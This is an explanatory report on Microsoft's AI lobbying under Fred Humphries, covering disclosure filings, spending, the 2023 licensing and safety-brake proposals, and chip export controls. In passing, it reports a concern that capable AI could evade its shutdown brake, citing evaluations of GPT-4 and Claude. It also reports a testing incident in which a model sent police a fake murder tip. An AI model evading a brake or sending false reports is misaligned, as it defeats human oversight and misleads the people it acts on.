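# Fred Humphries and Microsoft's lobbying on AI legislation in Washington

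## Humphries, his office and what its lobbying reports show

Fred Humphries is the Microsoft corporate vice president who runs US Government Affairs, the office that lobbies Congress, the executive branch and the states. Microsoft sells AI software, rents out data centres that run AI models and was an early backer of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, so almost any AI policy made in Washington affects its business. Since 2023 the company has proposed government licences for the most capable AI models and joined disputes over chip exports and whether states should write their own AI laws.

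Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and vice chair, announced most of those positions. Humphries's office appears in the public record mainly through the lobbying reports that federal law requires it to file every three months. The reports are a fair guide to how much Microsoft spends on lobbying and which bills it follows, but they reveal little about what it wants.

### Career

Humphries worked in Democratic politics before joining Microsoft. He was southern political director of the Democratic National Committee, chief of staff to Representative Sanford Bishop of Georgia and a senior policy adviser to Richard Gephardt, then the Democratic leader in the House. These jobs are listed in *Frederick S. Humphries, Jr*, a profile from ITIF, a technology think tank on whose board he sits. The Org's *Fred Humphries* also lists a job with Governor Ned Ray McWherter of Tennessee. Outside politics,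 he worked for the American Medical Association and the telephone company Qwest, according to Aspen Ideas Festival's *Fred Humphries*.

Microsoft hired Humphries in 2000 to build a team that would deal with governors, mayors and local officials in every state capital. It promoted him to managing director of US Government Affairs in 2009 and to corporate vice president in 2015. These dates come from *Fred Humphries*, his trustee biography at Meridian, a Washington diplomacy centre. In 2009 he succeeded Jack Krumholtz, who had been with Microsoft since 1995, and moved from the headquarters in Redmond to Washington. In *Microsoft Taps New Chief Lobbyist*, Eggerton remarked on Humphries's "strong Democratic ties", which by then included work on four presidential campaigns.

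Humphries still appears to be in the job. Microsoft's federal lobbying report of 20 July 2026 lists him as an active lobbyist in all thirteen of its issue areas, and the line for lobbyists who have stopped is blank.

### The office and the people around it

Meridian describes Humphries as Microsoft's chief public policy advocate on federal, state and civic affairs. He oversees the federal and state teams and the staff who deal with the United Nations, and he chairs an internal council that reviews the company's government affairs strategy worldwide. AI is one of his issues, along with privacy, trade, immigration and education.

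The July 2026 report lists a small in-house team of 14 lobbyists, including Humphries, up from 13 a year earlier. Several came from the committees they now lobby. According to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, Daniel Lerner worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee, Jonathan Schwantes and Danyelle Solomon for Senate Judiciary, Rose Laughlin for House Rules, and Frank Cavaliere for a Senate Commerce subcommittee.

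Neither Smith nor Lisa Monaco is on the list. Monaco, a former US deputy attorney general, joined Microsoft in 2025 as president of global affairs. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Taps New Legal Chief in Latest C-suite Reshuffle* includes her among the recruits to an in-house legal group that Smith led for more than a decade. Both can still meet officials without being listed, because the law makes a company list an employee only if that person makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time for the company on lobbying over three months. A president who meets a few senators and occasionally testifies falls well short of that time threshold.

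The responsible AI staff, who write Microsoft's internal rules for building and releasing AI systems, work in a separate group called Trusted Technology. *Tech Moves* (Stiffler, 2026) reported that Microsoft promoted Jenny Lay-Flurrie to corporate vice president of that group in September 2026. The promotion gave her the same rank as Humphries.

A dispute with the White House in October 2026 gives some idea of how Humphries and Smith divide the work. The administration had blocked Microsoft from sponsoring foreign workers for permanent residency, and Vice President JD Vance had accused the company of visa fraud. Humphries's office regularly lists high-skilled immigration in its lobbying reports, but it was Smith who answered. He told Politico that someone had failed to inform Vance accurately about Microsoft's numbers, according to *Microsoft's Brad Smith pushes back on Vice President JD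 Vance's visa fraud accusations* (Bishop, 2026).

Humphries has published very little on AI. He signed eight posts on Microsoft's policy blog between July 2015 and June 2021, on school science teaching, the party conventions of 2016, email privacy, two museums, racial equity and a technology alliance with Europe. None has AI in its title, and the last predates ChatGPT by more than a year. In a short talk for students, Auburn University's *Fred Humphries, Corporate VP of US Government Affairs, Microsoft*, he describes himself as an "ambassador" to the White House, Capitol Hill and the state capitals. He may well mean that he presents positions other people have settled, though Meridian also credits him with setting the company's strategy for dealing with governments. There isn't enough evidence to attribute Microsoft's AI positions to him personally.

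### How a Lobbying Disclosure Act report works

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbying firm files a separate report for each client and states its income from that client. A company with lobbyists on its own payroll files for itself and states its expenses. Both file quarterly, within about three weeks of the quarter's end, and give a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000.

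The lobbying expenses a company reports include its payments to outside firms, so adding the firms' reports to the company's counts those payments twice. For example, one professional services firm reported $50,000 of income from Microsoft for the second quarter of 2026, for tax work that touched on AI. That amount should already be included in Microsoft's own total.

Companies also use different accounting methods. A company may use the act's definition of lobbying, which covers only federal contacts, or the tax code's definition of lobbying costs that a business cannot deduct. The tax definition includes work on state legislation and appeals to the general public, but it covers fewer executive branch officials. Two companies with identical operations could therefore report different sums, so small differences between companies' totals mean little.

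Below the dollar figure, the filer lists the issue areas it lobbied on and, for each, the specific issues, the chambers and agencies it contacted and the people who did the lobbying. It does not have to divide the money among the issues or state whether it favours a bill. Microsoft's total of $2.39 million therefore covers AI, tax and a proposed high-speed railway in the Pacific Northwest, and nobody outside the company knows how much went to each.

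### What Microsoft spends, and what its rivals spend

Microsoft's in-house lobbying total rose from $2.35 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.57 million in the second, according to Quiver Quantitative (2025), a site that republishes the filings. The six-month total was $4.92 million, a pace of a little under $10 million a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the total was $2.39 million (Quiver Quantitative, 2026).

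Microsoft spent about $5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Subtracting the first quarter's spending leaves roughly $2.6 million for the second. According to the same summary, Microsoft's spending was about the same as in preceding years, so the AI boom has not visibly changed the total.

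It has changed other companies' totals. The table compares Microsoft's first quarter of 2026 with figures from Munis (2026), in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*. The 2025 numbers for Meta and Alphabet are approximate because Munis gives only the rounded change.

| Company | First quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | about $8.0 million | $7.1 million |
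| Alphabet | about $3.7 million | $4.13 million |
| Microsoft | $2.35 million | $2.39 million |
| Anthropic | $0.36 million | $1.56 million |
| OpenAI | $0.56 million | $1.02 million |

Eleven technology companies spent a combined $20 million in that quarter, according to *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026), by the political reform group Issue One. Microsoft's share was about 12%. Meta still spent the most of any Big Tech firm in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

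Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train on, spends less on lobbying than its size would suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic together reported $3.17 million for the second quarter, and Stan (2026) found in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic alone had passed Nvidia. Subtracting Anthropic's first quarter from its half-year total of $3.53 million gives $1.97 million for the second quarter, so Nvidia spent less than that.

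POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the in-house figures above total at most $5.1 million. POGO's figures are therefore not directly comparable with Microsoft's $2.39 million, probably because they include outside firms' reports.

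### The $130 million for AI lobbying

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the largest published figure, reporting that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025 and that Microsoft, Meta and Google led the spending.

According to its note on method, Bloomberg Government used reports from outside lobbying firms and excluded those that companies file for themselves. Its reporters searched for about three dozen keywords, including "AI" and "large language model" but also "big data", "robotics", "internet of things" and "smart glasses". If a report contained any of them, they counted all the income it listed, because firms do not itemise their income by issue.

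The $130 million therefore excludes the salaries in Humphries's office but includes fees for work that had little to do with AI, as long as a keyword appeared in the same report. The $50,000 tax contract would count in full. Microsoft ranks near the top because it pays outside firms a good deal and those firms often mention AI. It may also lobby on AI more than most companies, as one would expect, but the method cannot show whether it does. The head of one lobbying firm told the reporters, "Every client has AI embedded now." If that is right, the measure will come closer to counting all corporate lobbying.

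The count also misses things. Firms that advise a company on strategy without contacting officials need not report their fees at all.

### One report, read closely

Conor Magee signed Microsoft's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter on the afternoon of 20 July, the day it was due. The first of its thirteen issue areas, for the computer industry, holds 33 items. AI comes up there as "Issues related to Artificial Intelligence (AI), including Facial Recognition", as "AI Legislation", and as "AI Fraud and Open Data". The defence section adds the Pentagon's policy on AI and its adoption of the technology. (The word "licensing" at the head of the computer list probably refers to software licences and not to the licences for AI models that Microsoft proposed in 2023, since it sits beside competition and government procurement.)

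For this one area, Microsoft reports contacts with both houses of Congress and 25 departments and agencies, including the Postal Service. It does not specify which agencies it contacted about which items, so it is unknown whether anyone discussed AI legislation with the Commerce Department or only cloud procurement.

The entry "AI Legislation" gives little detail. The act asks filers to give bill numbers "to the maximum extent practicable", and the entry could cover a licensing law, a bill to override state laws or any other AI bill. Microsoft's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the first quarter of 2025, published by the U.S. Senate, lists the CREATE AI Act and "Authorization and Funding for the US AI Safety Institute", the government body set up to test advanced models. Neither appears in the report for the first quarter of 2026. There may be an innocent reason, such as talks about drafts that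 had no number yet, although Microsoft writes "no bill number" beside measures of that kind elsewhere in the same report.

Some entries are also out of date. The July 2026 report still lists the EU–US Privacy Shield, a data-transfer agreement that the European Court of Justice struck down in 2020. The 2025 report gives the NO FAKES Act its bill number from the previous Congress. Somebody evidently copies the text from one quarter to the next, so an old item is weak evidence of recent lobbying. A new item is better evidence, such as the AI Ready Data Act, which appears in the second quarter of 2026 but not in the first.

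Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to an American Action Forum count that POGO cites. The table lists the AI and child safety bills in Microsoft's two reports that can be compared with the company's public conduct, along with the closest thing it has said or done on each.

| Bill | What it concerns | Microsoft's reports | Nearest public statement or act |
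|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act | Shared computing and data for AI researchers | 2025 | Gave computing to the pilot scheme |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones | 2025 | Described its own compliance in May 2026 |
| NO FAKES Act | Unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness | 2025 and 2026 | Urged action on abusive AI content in general |
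| AI Fraud Accountability Act | Fraud committed with AI | 2026 | Smith called for a "deepfake fraud statute" |
| AI Ready Data Act | Data prepared for use by AI | 2026 | No known position |
| GUARD Act | Children's use of AI companions | 2026 | No known position |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Platforms' duties towards minors | 2025 and 2026 | Smith endorsed an earlier version |

The CREATE AI Act would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. Academic researchers can rarely afford the computing that AI companies use, and the resource would give them shared access to it. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024 with donated computing, and Microsoft was among the donors. Its donation suggests sympathy for the bill. A permanent program might also buy cloud computing, which Microsoft sells. Legis1 includes the bill in its account of Microsoft's lobbying agenda.

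### Deepfakes and child safety

Microsoft's public statements and lobbying reports match best on deepfakes. In its white paper *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content*, Microsoft asked lawmakers, civil society and its own industry to move faster. Smith asked Congress for a "deepfake fraud statute" that would make it easier to prosecute people who use AI imitations to cheat others, according to Tech.co's *Microsoft Wants to Outlaw AI-Generated Abuse and Scams*. The AI Fraud Accountability Act appears from its title to be close to what he asked for, but the lobbying report does not establish that Microsoft supports this particular text.

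Microsoft wrote to fourteen senators of both parties about the sharing of intimate images without consent, which it called "a horrific form of abuse". The letter came from its Washington office at 901 K Street, the address on the lobbying reports. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish these images, whether real or AI-generated, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. When the platform duties took effect in May 2026, Microsoft published *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery*, in which it promised easier reporting. In a separate reply to Senator Mark Warner, Microsoft instead emphasized voluntary measures, with grants for AI education and media literacy.

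A fraud statute applies to people who misuse AI tools, while the GUARD Act would apply to companies that offer chatbots. It would require age checks and keep AI companions away from minors. Microsoft, which offers the Copilot chatbot, has taken no known public position on the bill. But the company has supported legislation that would cover part of its own business. Smith endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act in January 2024, when most of the large social media companies had not. That bill would put duties on online platforms, including video games, and Microsoft owns Xbox.

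## Licences and safety brakes for advanced AI

In May 2023 Microsoft asked governments for rules that would restrict its own business far more than any child safety bill would. Companies would need a licence to develop or deploy the most capable AI models, and the data centres running those models would also need one. That September Smith told a Senate subcommittee that Microsoft supported a licensing plan that two of the subcommittee's members had drafted.

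Microsoft's last known explicit endorsement of licensing was in October 2023. The company is not known to have retracted it, and in October 2026 Smith again raised the idea of government approval of frontier models before release, apparently without using the word "licence". Humphries has made no known public statement on licensing, and the "AI Legislation" entry in his office's lobbying reports is too vague to show whether the office lobbied on it.

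### The 2023 blueprint

Microsoft published *Governing AI* on 25 May 2023, nine days after Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for a licensing regime. Microsoft endorsed his request. The two companies were hardly independent of each other, since OpenAI had trained GPT-4, its best model at the time, in a Microsoft data centre.

The paper makes five recommendations to governments:

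1. Build on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies that sell the US government AI for critical decisions would have to attest that they follow it.
2. Require safety brakes on AI systems that control critical infrastructure.
3. Write separate rules for AI applications, the models beneath them and the data centres that run the models.
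4. Make AI more transparent, with labels on AI-generated content and a public registry of high-risk systems, and give academics and non-profits access to AI resources.
5. Form partnerships between governments and companies that use AI against social problems, including deepfakes.

In *Governing AI*, his talk at the launch in Washington, Smith called the layered rules "the most substantive part" of the paper. The table shows what Microsoft wanted at each layer.

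| Layer | Example from 2023 | Proposed duties |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot | Obey existing law, with new law in some areas |
| Highly capable models | GPT-4 | Pass safety and security tests and obtain a licence |
| AI data centres | The Iowa site where OpenAI trained GPT-4 | Obtain a licence, secure the site, check some customers and hold a safety brake |

Microsoft thought existing law would often be enough for AI applications. For example, the law that bars a bank from discriminating by race or gender in mortgage decisions also applies when the bank uses AI to make them. Regulators and courts would need more AI expertise to enforce such laws. Most of Microsoft's customers use AI at the application layer, so the heaviest new rules would not have applied to them.

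### The licence for models

A new government agency would license only the small number of models at the frontier. The agency would need a way to identify them, and the easiest thing to measure is the amount of computing a developer uses in training.

Microsoft recommended starting with a threshold based on computing power but warned that it would not work for long. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same level of ability with less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below a fixed limit. Microsoft wanted governments to move quickly to a threshold based on what a model can do. That would track the risk better, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the rule applied to it.

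Licensed developers would notify the regulator before large training runs, assess their models for dangerous abilities and have experts inside and outside the company test them before release. They would also share safety information with the regulator and keep monitoring their models after release.

Microsoft was less clear about when a developer would need the licence. It wrote of a licence "to develop or deploy" a model, which suggests that a company might need permission before it starts training. But in Microsoft's diagram of the scheme, the safety requirements come first and the licence covers deployment. The timing matters because a developer refused a licence after training would have an expensive model it could not sell.

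### The licence for data centres

Few companies own the machines needed to train the largest models. At the Iowa site, Microsoft had built a single system for OpenAI's exclusive use, with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 advanced graphics chips. A regulator could keep track of a few dozen sites like that one more easily than everyone who writes AI software.

To get a licence, a data centre operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly show that it complied with export controls. Microsoft took its other main duty from banking, where the law makes banks verify their customers' identities and monitor transactions to catch money laundering. It called its version "KY3C", for three things that companies should know:

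- **Cloud:** the developer of a powerful model would use only licensed data centres.
- **Customer:** for sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with a customer would check who that customer is. This could be the cloud provider, the model's developer or the seller of an application.
- **Content:** people would be able to tell from a label or other mark that AI had made a video or audio file.

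Microsoft also suggested that data centres report any computing use that looks like a large training run. The regulator could compare these reports with developers' own notices to find companies that had not obtained a licence. Cloud providers would in effect be reporting on their customers, and Microsoft acknowledged that it had not worked out who should collect and keep the customer data.

### One model from training to release

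A company planning to train a general-purpose model above the computing threshold would rent capacity in a licensed data centre or get a licence for its own site, and would notify the regulator of the training run. The data centre operator would also report the heavy use of its chips.

The company checks the model at several points during training. At one of them it finds that the model can write working malware. It records this in its risk assessment, adds safeguards and gives the model to its own testers and outside experts.

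The regulator then decides whether to license the model and for which uses. Microsoft wanted the limits on deployment to depend on how well users and regulators could manage the remaining risk, so the regulator might let vetted security firms use the model but refuse a general release.

After approval, the model runs only in licensed data centres, and customers with sensitive uses have to identify themselves. The company monitors the model for failures and reports any that affect safety to the regulator. If an electricity company later uses the model to control part of its grid, the rules on safety brakes also apply.

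Microsoft's licensing proposal left out a lot that a working law would need, including a deadline for the regulator's decision, a test result that would disqualify an application and a penalty for training a model without a licence.

### The 2023 safety brake

Microsoft took the idea of a safety brake for AI from lifts. At the New York World's Fair in 1854, Elisha Otis stood on a hoisted platform and cut the cable, and a brake stopped the platform from falling. Cities later made such brakes compulsory. Microsoft wanted safety brakes to be compulsory for AI that controls electricity grids, water systems, emergency services or city traffic.

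Microsoft's "Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future" suggested that governments deciding which AI systems need safety brakes begin with those that affect large networks, handle physical inputs or outputs, run at least partly on their own and could cause large-scale harm. A chatbot that answers a power company's customers would not need a safety brake.

Developers would have to build in a safety brake to switch the system off if it behaved in unintended ways, and operators would have to test the brake regularly. The licensed data centre would have a separate brake in case the first failed.

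Microsoft raised the concern that a capable AI system could get round its safety brake. It replied that outside experts at the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found that neither could evade human control. That was a reasonable answer for the models of 2023, but it offered no assurance about later ones, and Microsoft accepted that testing would have to continue. A brake in the data centre should be harder for a model to disable than one in the application, though Microsoft gave no design for either.

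### Smith's Senate testimony

On 12 September 2023 Smith testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had just published a framework for regulating AI, a short outline that was not yet a bill. Under it, an independent oversight body would license advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Developers would have to test their models before release, and the body could audit them.

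In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) called the framework "a strong and positive step" and said Microsoft supported its approach to licensing. He argued that the risks of frontier models were too important to leave to self-regulation alone, and repeated Microsoft's requests for licensed data centres, customer checks and safety brakes.

Smith made two points that went beyond the blueprint. He wanted a model evaluated as safe in one country to qualify as safe in others, much as an airliner can fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. He also thought Congress should replace Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, with rules better suited to AI.

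Smith's own licensing proposal was narrower than the senators'. He wanted licences for a "discrete class" of frontier models and thought that most AI, including software that recognises patterns in images, needed no new legislation. The senators' plan would have covered facial recognition, which is software of that kind. Smith still praised their "risk-based approach" to models and uses, and left the details for later. Congress has not passed a licensing law.

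### Who would benefit from licences

Critics had attacked the idea well before Smith testified. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, argued in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that some AI executives wanted regulation because they would profit from it. He said it would create a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors.

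Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, compared a licence to train a model with a licence to write code. He expected licensing to concentrate power. IBM also opposed licensing. All of these critics had a commercial interest in open models or start-ups. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had no such interest, reached a similar conclusion and added that licences would become impossible to enforce as training got cheaper.

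Microsoft had anticipated part of the objection. Its licence would apply to only a handful of models. Developers could choose among several licensed data centres. They could also get their own data centres licensed, as could a power company that did not want to depend on a cloud provider.

A start-up would still have to pay for similar tests and paperwork out of much smaller revenue than Microsoft, which already had almost 350 people working on responsible AI. Requiring developers to use licensed data centres would also bring business to the companies that own them, and Microsoft is one of the largest data-centre owners.

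Licensing is harder to apply to open models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run the model anywhere. Under the 2023 plan, highly capable models could run only in licensed data centres, so only models below the threshold could be open. Smith told the senators that the effect on open models needed serious thought and that he wanted open source to keep flourishing, but he proposed no exemption.

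The critics were probably right about the effect on competition. Microsoft's motive is harder to judge, because the company stood to gain from licences but was also offering to let a regulator decide whether it could sell its most important new products.

### Microsoft's position since 2023

In its October 2023 response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft again backed licensing, supporting a coordinated global regime for frontier models, according to *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

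A year later, in November 2024, Smith and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, signed a joint policy statement with Andreessen, one of the critics, and his partner Ben Horowitz. They wanted new AI rules only where the benefits outweighed the costs, asked governments to concentrate on the misuse of AI and defended open-source models. Licensing fits badly with a focus on misuse, because a licence applies before anybody has misused anything. But the signatories did not reject licences by name.

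Smith testified before the Senate again in May 2025, concentrating on electricity, skills and chip exports. Altman, whose call for licences Microsoft had endorsed two years earlier, told the same hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

In February 2026 Smith told a summit in India that AI companies could behave well on matters like child safety and the future of work without a law to make them (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). This may be compatible with his 2023 testimony, although it sounds like the opposite. In 2023 he was talking about the dangers of frontier models, and a person can believe that companies know what is right and still want a law for those that don't do it. The remark was still odd coming from someone who had endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act.

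By July, Brad Smith was complaining that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", in an interview with Nolan (*Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, 2026). He added that businesses could not plan without rules (The Next Web, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith*, 2026).

### The October 2026 proposals

*Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Smith described three measures in a BBC interview released on 11 October 2026: a safety brake, a legal requirement to write incident reports, and a role for government evaluators in deciding whether companies may release frontier models. Smith called the evaluators the most important of these.

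Under a duty to report incidents, people would have a right to know if an AI agent broke into their computer systems, as they already do after a data breach. Microsoft has an incident response programme, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), so complying would probably cost it less than it would cost a company without one.

Smith wanted all this in law. Technology leaders had recently signed a commitment on frontier AI at a summit hosted by President Trump, but it is voluntary and carries no penalties (Sunil, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules*, 2026). Constantin reported that Smith considered such pledges a good step but no longer enough. Two days after the interview, Smith told reporters in Dublin that AI needed "real and effective safety standards" (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety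 Standards*, 2026).

Whether he was asking for licences again depends on whether the evaluators could block a release. Requiring a government evaluator's approval before a company can release a frontier model is effectively licensing. If the evaluators only have to test the model first, the company can still release it whatever they find.

Constantin framed the issue as whether evaluators should "sign off" models, which suggests a power to refuse. According to *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Smith wanted independent evaluators to be able to vet new developments, which may or may not include that power. He thought Britain should lead because of its AI Security Institute. But the institute gets early access to models through voluntary agreements, so at present it can test a model but not block it. A May 2026 post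 on Microsoft's *Responsible AI* blog page covered the company's own work with the institute.

Microsoft therefore appears open to some form of government approval for frontier models, but there is not enough evidence to say that it still supports the licensing regime it proposed in 2023. Smith is not known to have mentioned licences for data centres in October 2026, and Microsoft does not seem to have put the new proposals in a policy paper. Judging by their titles, the three October posts on the same blog page are about education and AI literacy.

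### How the brake changed

The brake is the part of the 2023 plan that Smith most clearly kept. The table compares the two versions.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Those that control critical infrastructure | Those that control critical infrastructure or autonomous devices |
| Location of the brake | In the AI system and in the data centre | With the company that runs the model and in the cloud |
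| Testing | Operators test it regularly | No known detail |
| Licensed data centre | Required | No known detail |

The main addition is autonomous devices, which would presumably include driverless cars and robots that have no connection to a power grid or water system. Both versions would impose legal duties, whereas Nadella's October 2026 advice that AI companies make sure they can stop their models is not binding.

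Neither version clearly covers an AI agent that works only with software. Constantin mentions a recent case in which one of Anthropic's models sent the police a fake murder tip during testing. The model controlled no device or infrastructure, so a brake requirement limited to those would not have applied. Smith may have meant something broader, since Sunil reported the brake only as a way to halt potentially harmful activity. A law would have to settle this, because the danger Smith stressed in the interview was AI agents that break into other people's systems.

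## Export controls on chips and models

Companies need permission from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send advanced AI chips to much of the world. These export controls affect Microsoft because it buys scarce chips and operates data centres abroad. They are separate from the licensing requirements Microsoft proposed in 2023, which Congress never enacted.

Microsoft opposed the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited how many chips the company could place in many foreign countries. Smith argued publicly against the rule. Microsoft reportedly backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have limited Nvidia's chip sales to China. Humphries is not known to have spoken publicly about either measure.

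### How the diffusion rule worked

The Biden administration issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The preamble to the Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that in effect sorted countries into three tiers.

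| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| One | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No cap |
| Two | Most other countries, including Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates | A national cap of about 50,000 chips for 2025 to 2027 |
| Three | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Licences normally refused |

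The Commerce Department's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) sets a country's cap at 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. The figure of 50,000 chips comes from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Officials would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them after that. A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with Washington's could double its cap.

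The cap would not have affected many buyers. An order of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. A company from a second-tier country could apply for trusted status, which let it acquire up to 320,000 chips in a country over two years. Microsoft could apply for a different status, open to companies based in the first tier, which let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the third tier without a licence for each shipment.

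In return, a US company with this status had to observe three limits on where it put its computing power:

- no more than 50% outside the United States
- no more than 25% outside the first tier
- no more than 7% in any single country outside the first tier.

Suppose such a company owns one million identical chips. It must keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It can put the other 500,000 in allied countries such as Britain and Japan, or send up to 250,000 of them to second-tier countries. No second-tier country can have more than 70,000, so the company would need at least four such countries to reach the 250,000 limit.

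To have 80,000 chips in India, the company would have to own about 1.14 million in total and keep at least half of them in the United States. Growth in one second-tier country therefore depended on much larger growth elsewhere.

The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted published weights and let approved companies sell foreign customers access to a model over the internet.

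### Smith's case against the caps

Nvidia criticised the rule as soon as it came out, while Microsoft waited until late February, as GZERO Media's *Did Biden's chip rules go too far* noted. Smith then set out his objections in a Microsoft blog post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*.

Smith supported parts of the rule, including the requirements that advanced chips go to certified, secure data centres and that operators stop chips and AI services from reaching adversaries. These requirements resembled the customer checks Microsoft had proposed for cloud providers in 2023. Smith also wanted the Commerce Department to have enough resources to approve applications faster and catch smugglers.

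Smith wanted to remove the numerical limits on second-tier countries. Microsoft had data centres in many of them, and he named Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Customers that build their businesses on a cloud service need to know that they can buy more computing later, and Smith reported that customers in these countries already doubted that they could. He argued that they would look for another supplier and that the rule would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector".

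He aimed the argument at the new administration, praising Vice President Vance's recent speech on AI and presenting data centres abroad as a way to reduce the trade deficit. For example, Microsoft had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland that would use electrical generators made in Indiana.

### The best reply to Smith

The Biden White House did not directly answer the claim about China, but its description of the rule addressed much of it. Small orders were exempt, trusted companies could buy far more than the national cap, and Microsoft could have placed a large number of chips abroad. Countries that wanted more chips could reach an agreement with Washington. On this view, the caps gave the United States bargaining power, and few customers had a reason to switch suppliers.

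Security standards also cannot fully replace caps. They make theft or misuse of chips less likely, but a host government could still change sides or seize a data centre. The rule required operators to have procedures for preventing seizure, evidently because of this risk. A cap limits how much computing power the United States could lose in that way, and it helps keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and allied countries.

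China could replace American suppliers only if it had enough good chips to export. Smith undercut his own warning when he told the Senate in May that China was offering developing countries subsidised access to "scarce chips".

His point about confidence is stronger. The rule set national caps only up to 2027, and officials would review later caps every year. A bank or ministry in Warsaw could not have known what it would be able to buy in 2030. That is a good argument for longer-term guarantees, but it doesn't show that buyers would have turned to Chinese suppliers instead.

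### The Senate hearing and the end of the rule

Smith repeated his case to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. In his written testimony, *Winning the AI race* (Smith, 2025), he named exports as one of three national priorities, alongside innovation and the wider use of AI at home. Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries, and he expected the "fastest first mover" to win most of the market.

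Smith cited the history of telecommunications as evidence. Western companies such as Ericsson and Nokia set the early standards, but Chinese subsidies then helped Huawei sell its equipment across the developing world. Smith expected countries that adopted a Chinese AI platform to stay with it too. He again asked the administration to remove the caps and keep the security standards.

Later that month the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It told enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Companies never had to comply, so nobody found out whether the caps would have driven customers to China.

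The timing does not show that Smith persuaded anyone. Nvidia had opposed the rule for longer, and the Trump administration disliked such limits on American chipmakers, as CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* describes. The department also went further than Microsoft had asked, dropping the security standards along with the caps.

### Chips for the Emirates

After the diffusion rule ended, Microsoft still needed export licenses to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, where it plans to spend $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029. That sum includes a $1.5 billion stake in G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company.

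Microsoft says it obtained licences under Biden that let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the country. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more, as much newer GB300s. The number of physical chips is far smaller, because one GB300 has the computing power of many A100s.

Microsoft described the conditions as "updated and stringent technology safeguards" but did not publish them in full. Its binding agreement with G42 requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards in areas including cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer checks. Microsoft drafted the agreement in consultation with the US and UAE governments, and with members and staff of both parties in Congress. It did not say which of its employees handled those talks.

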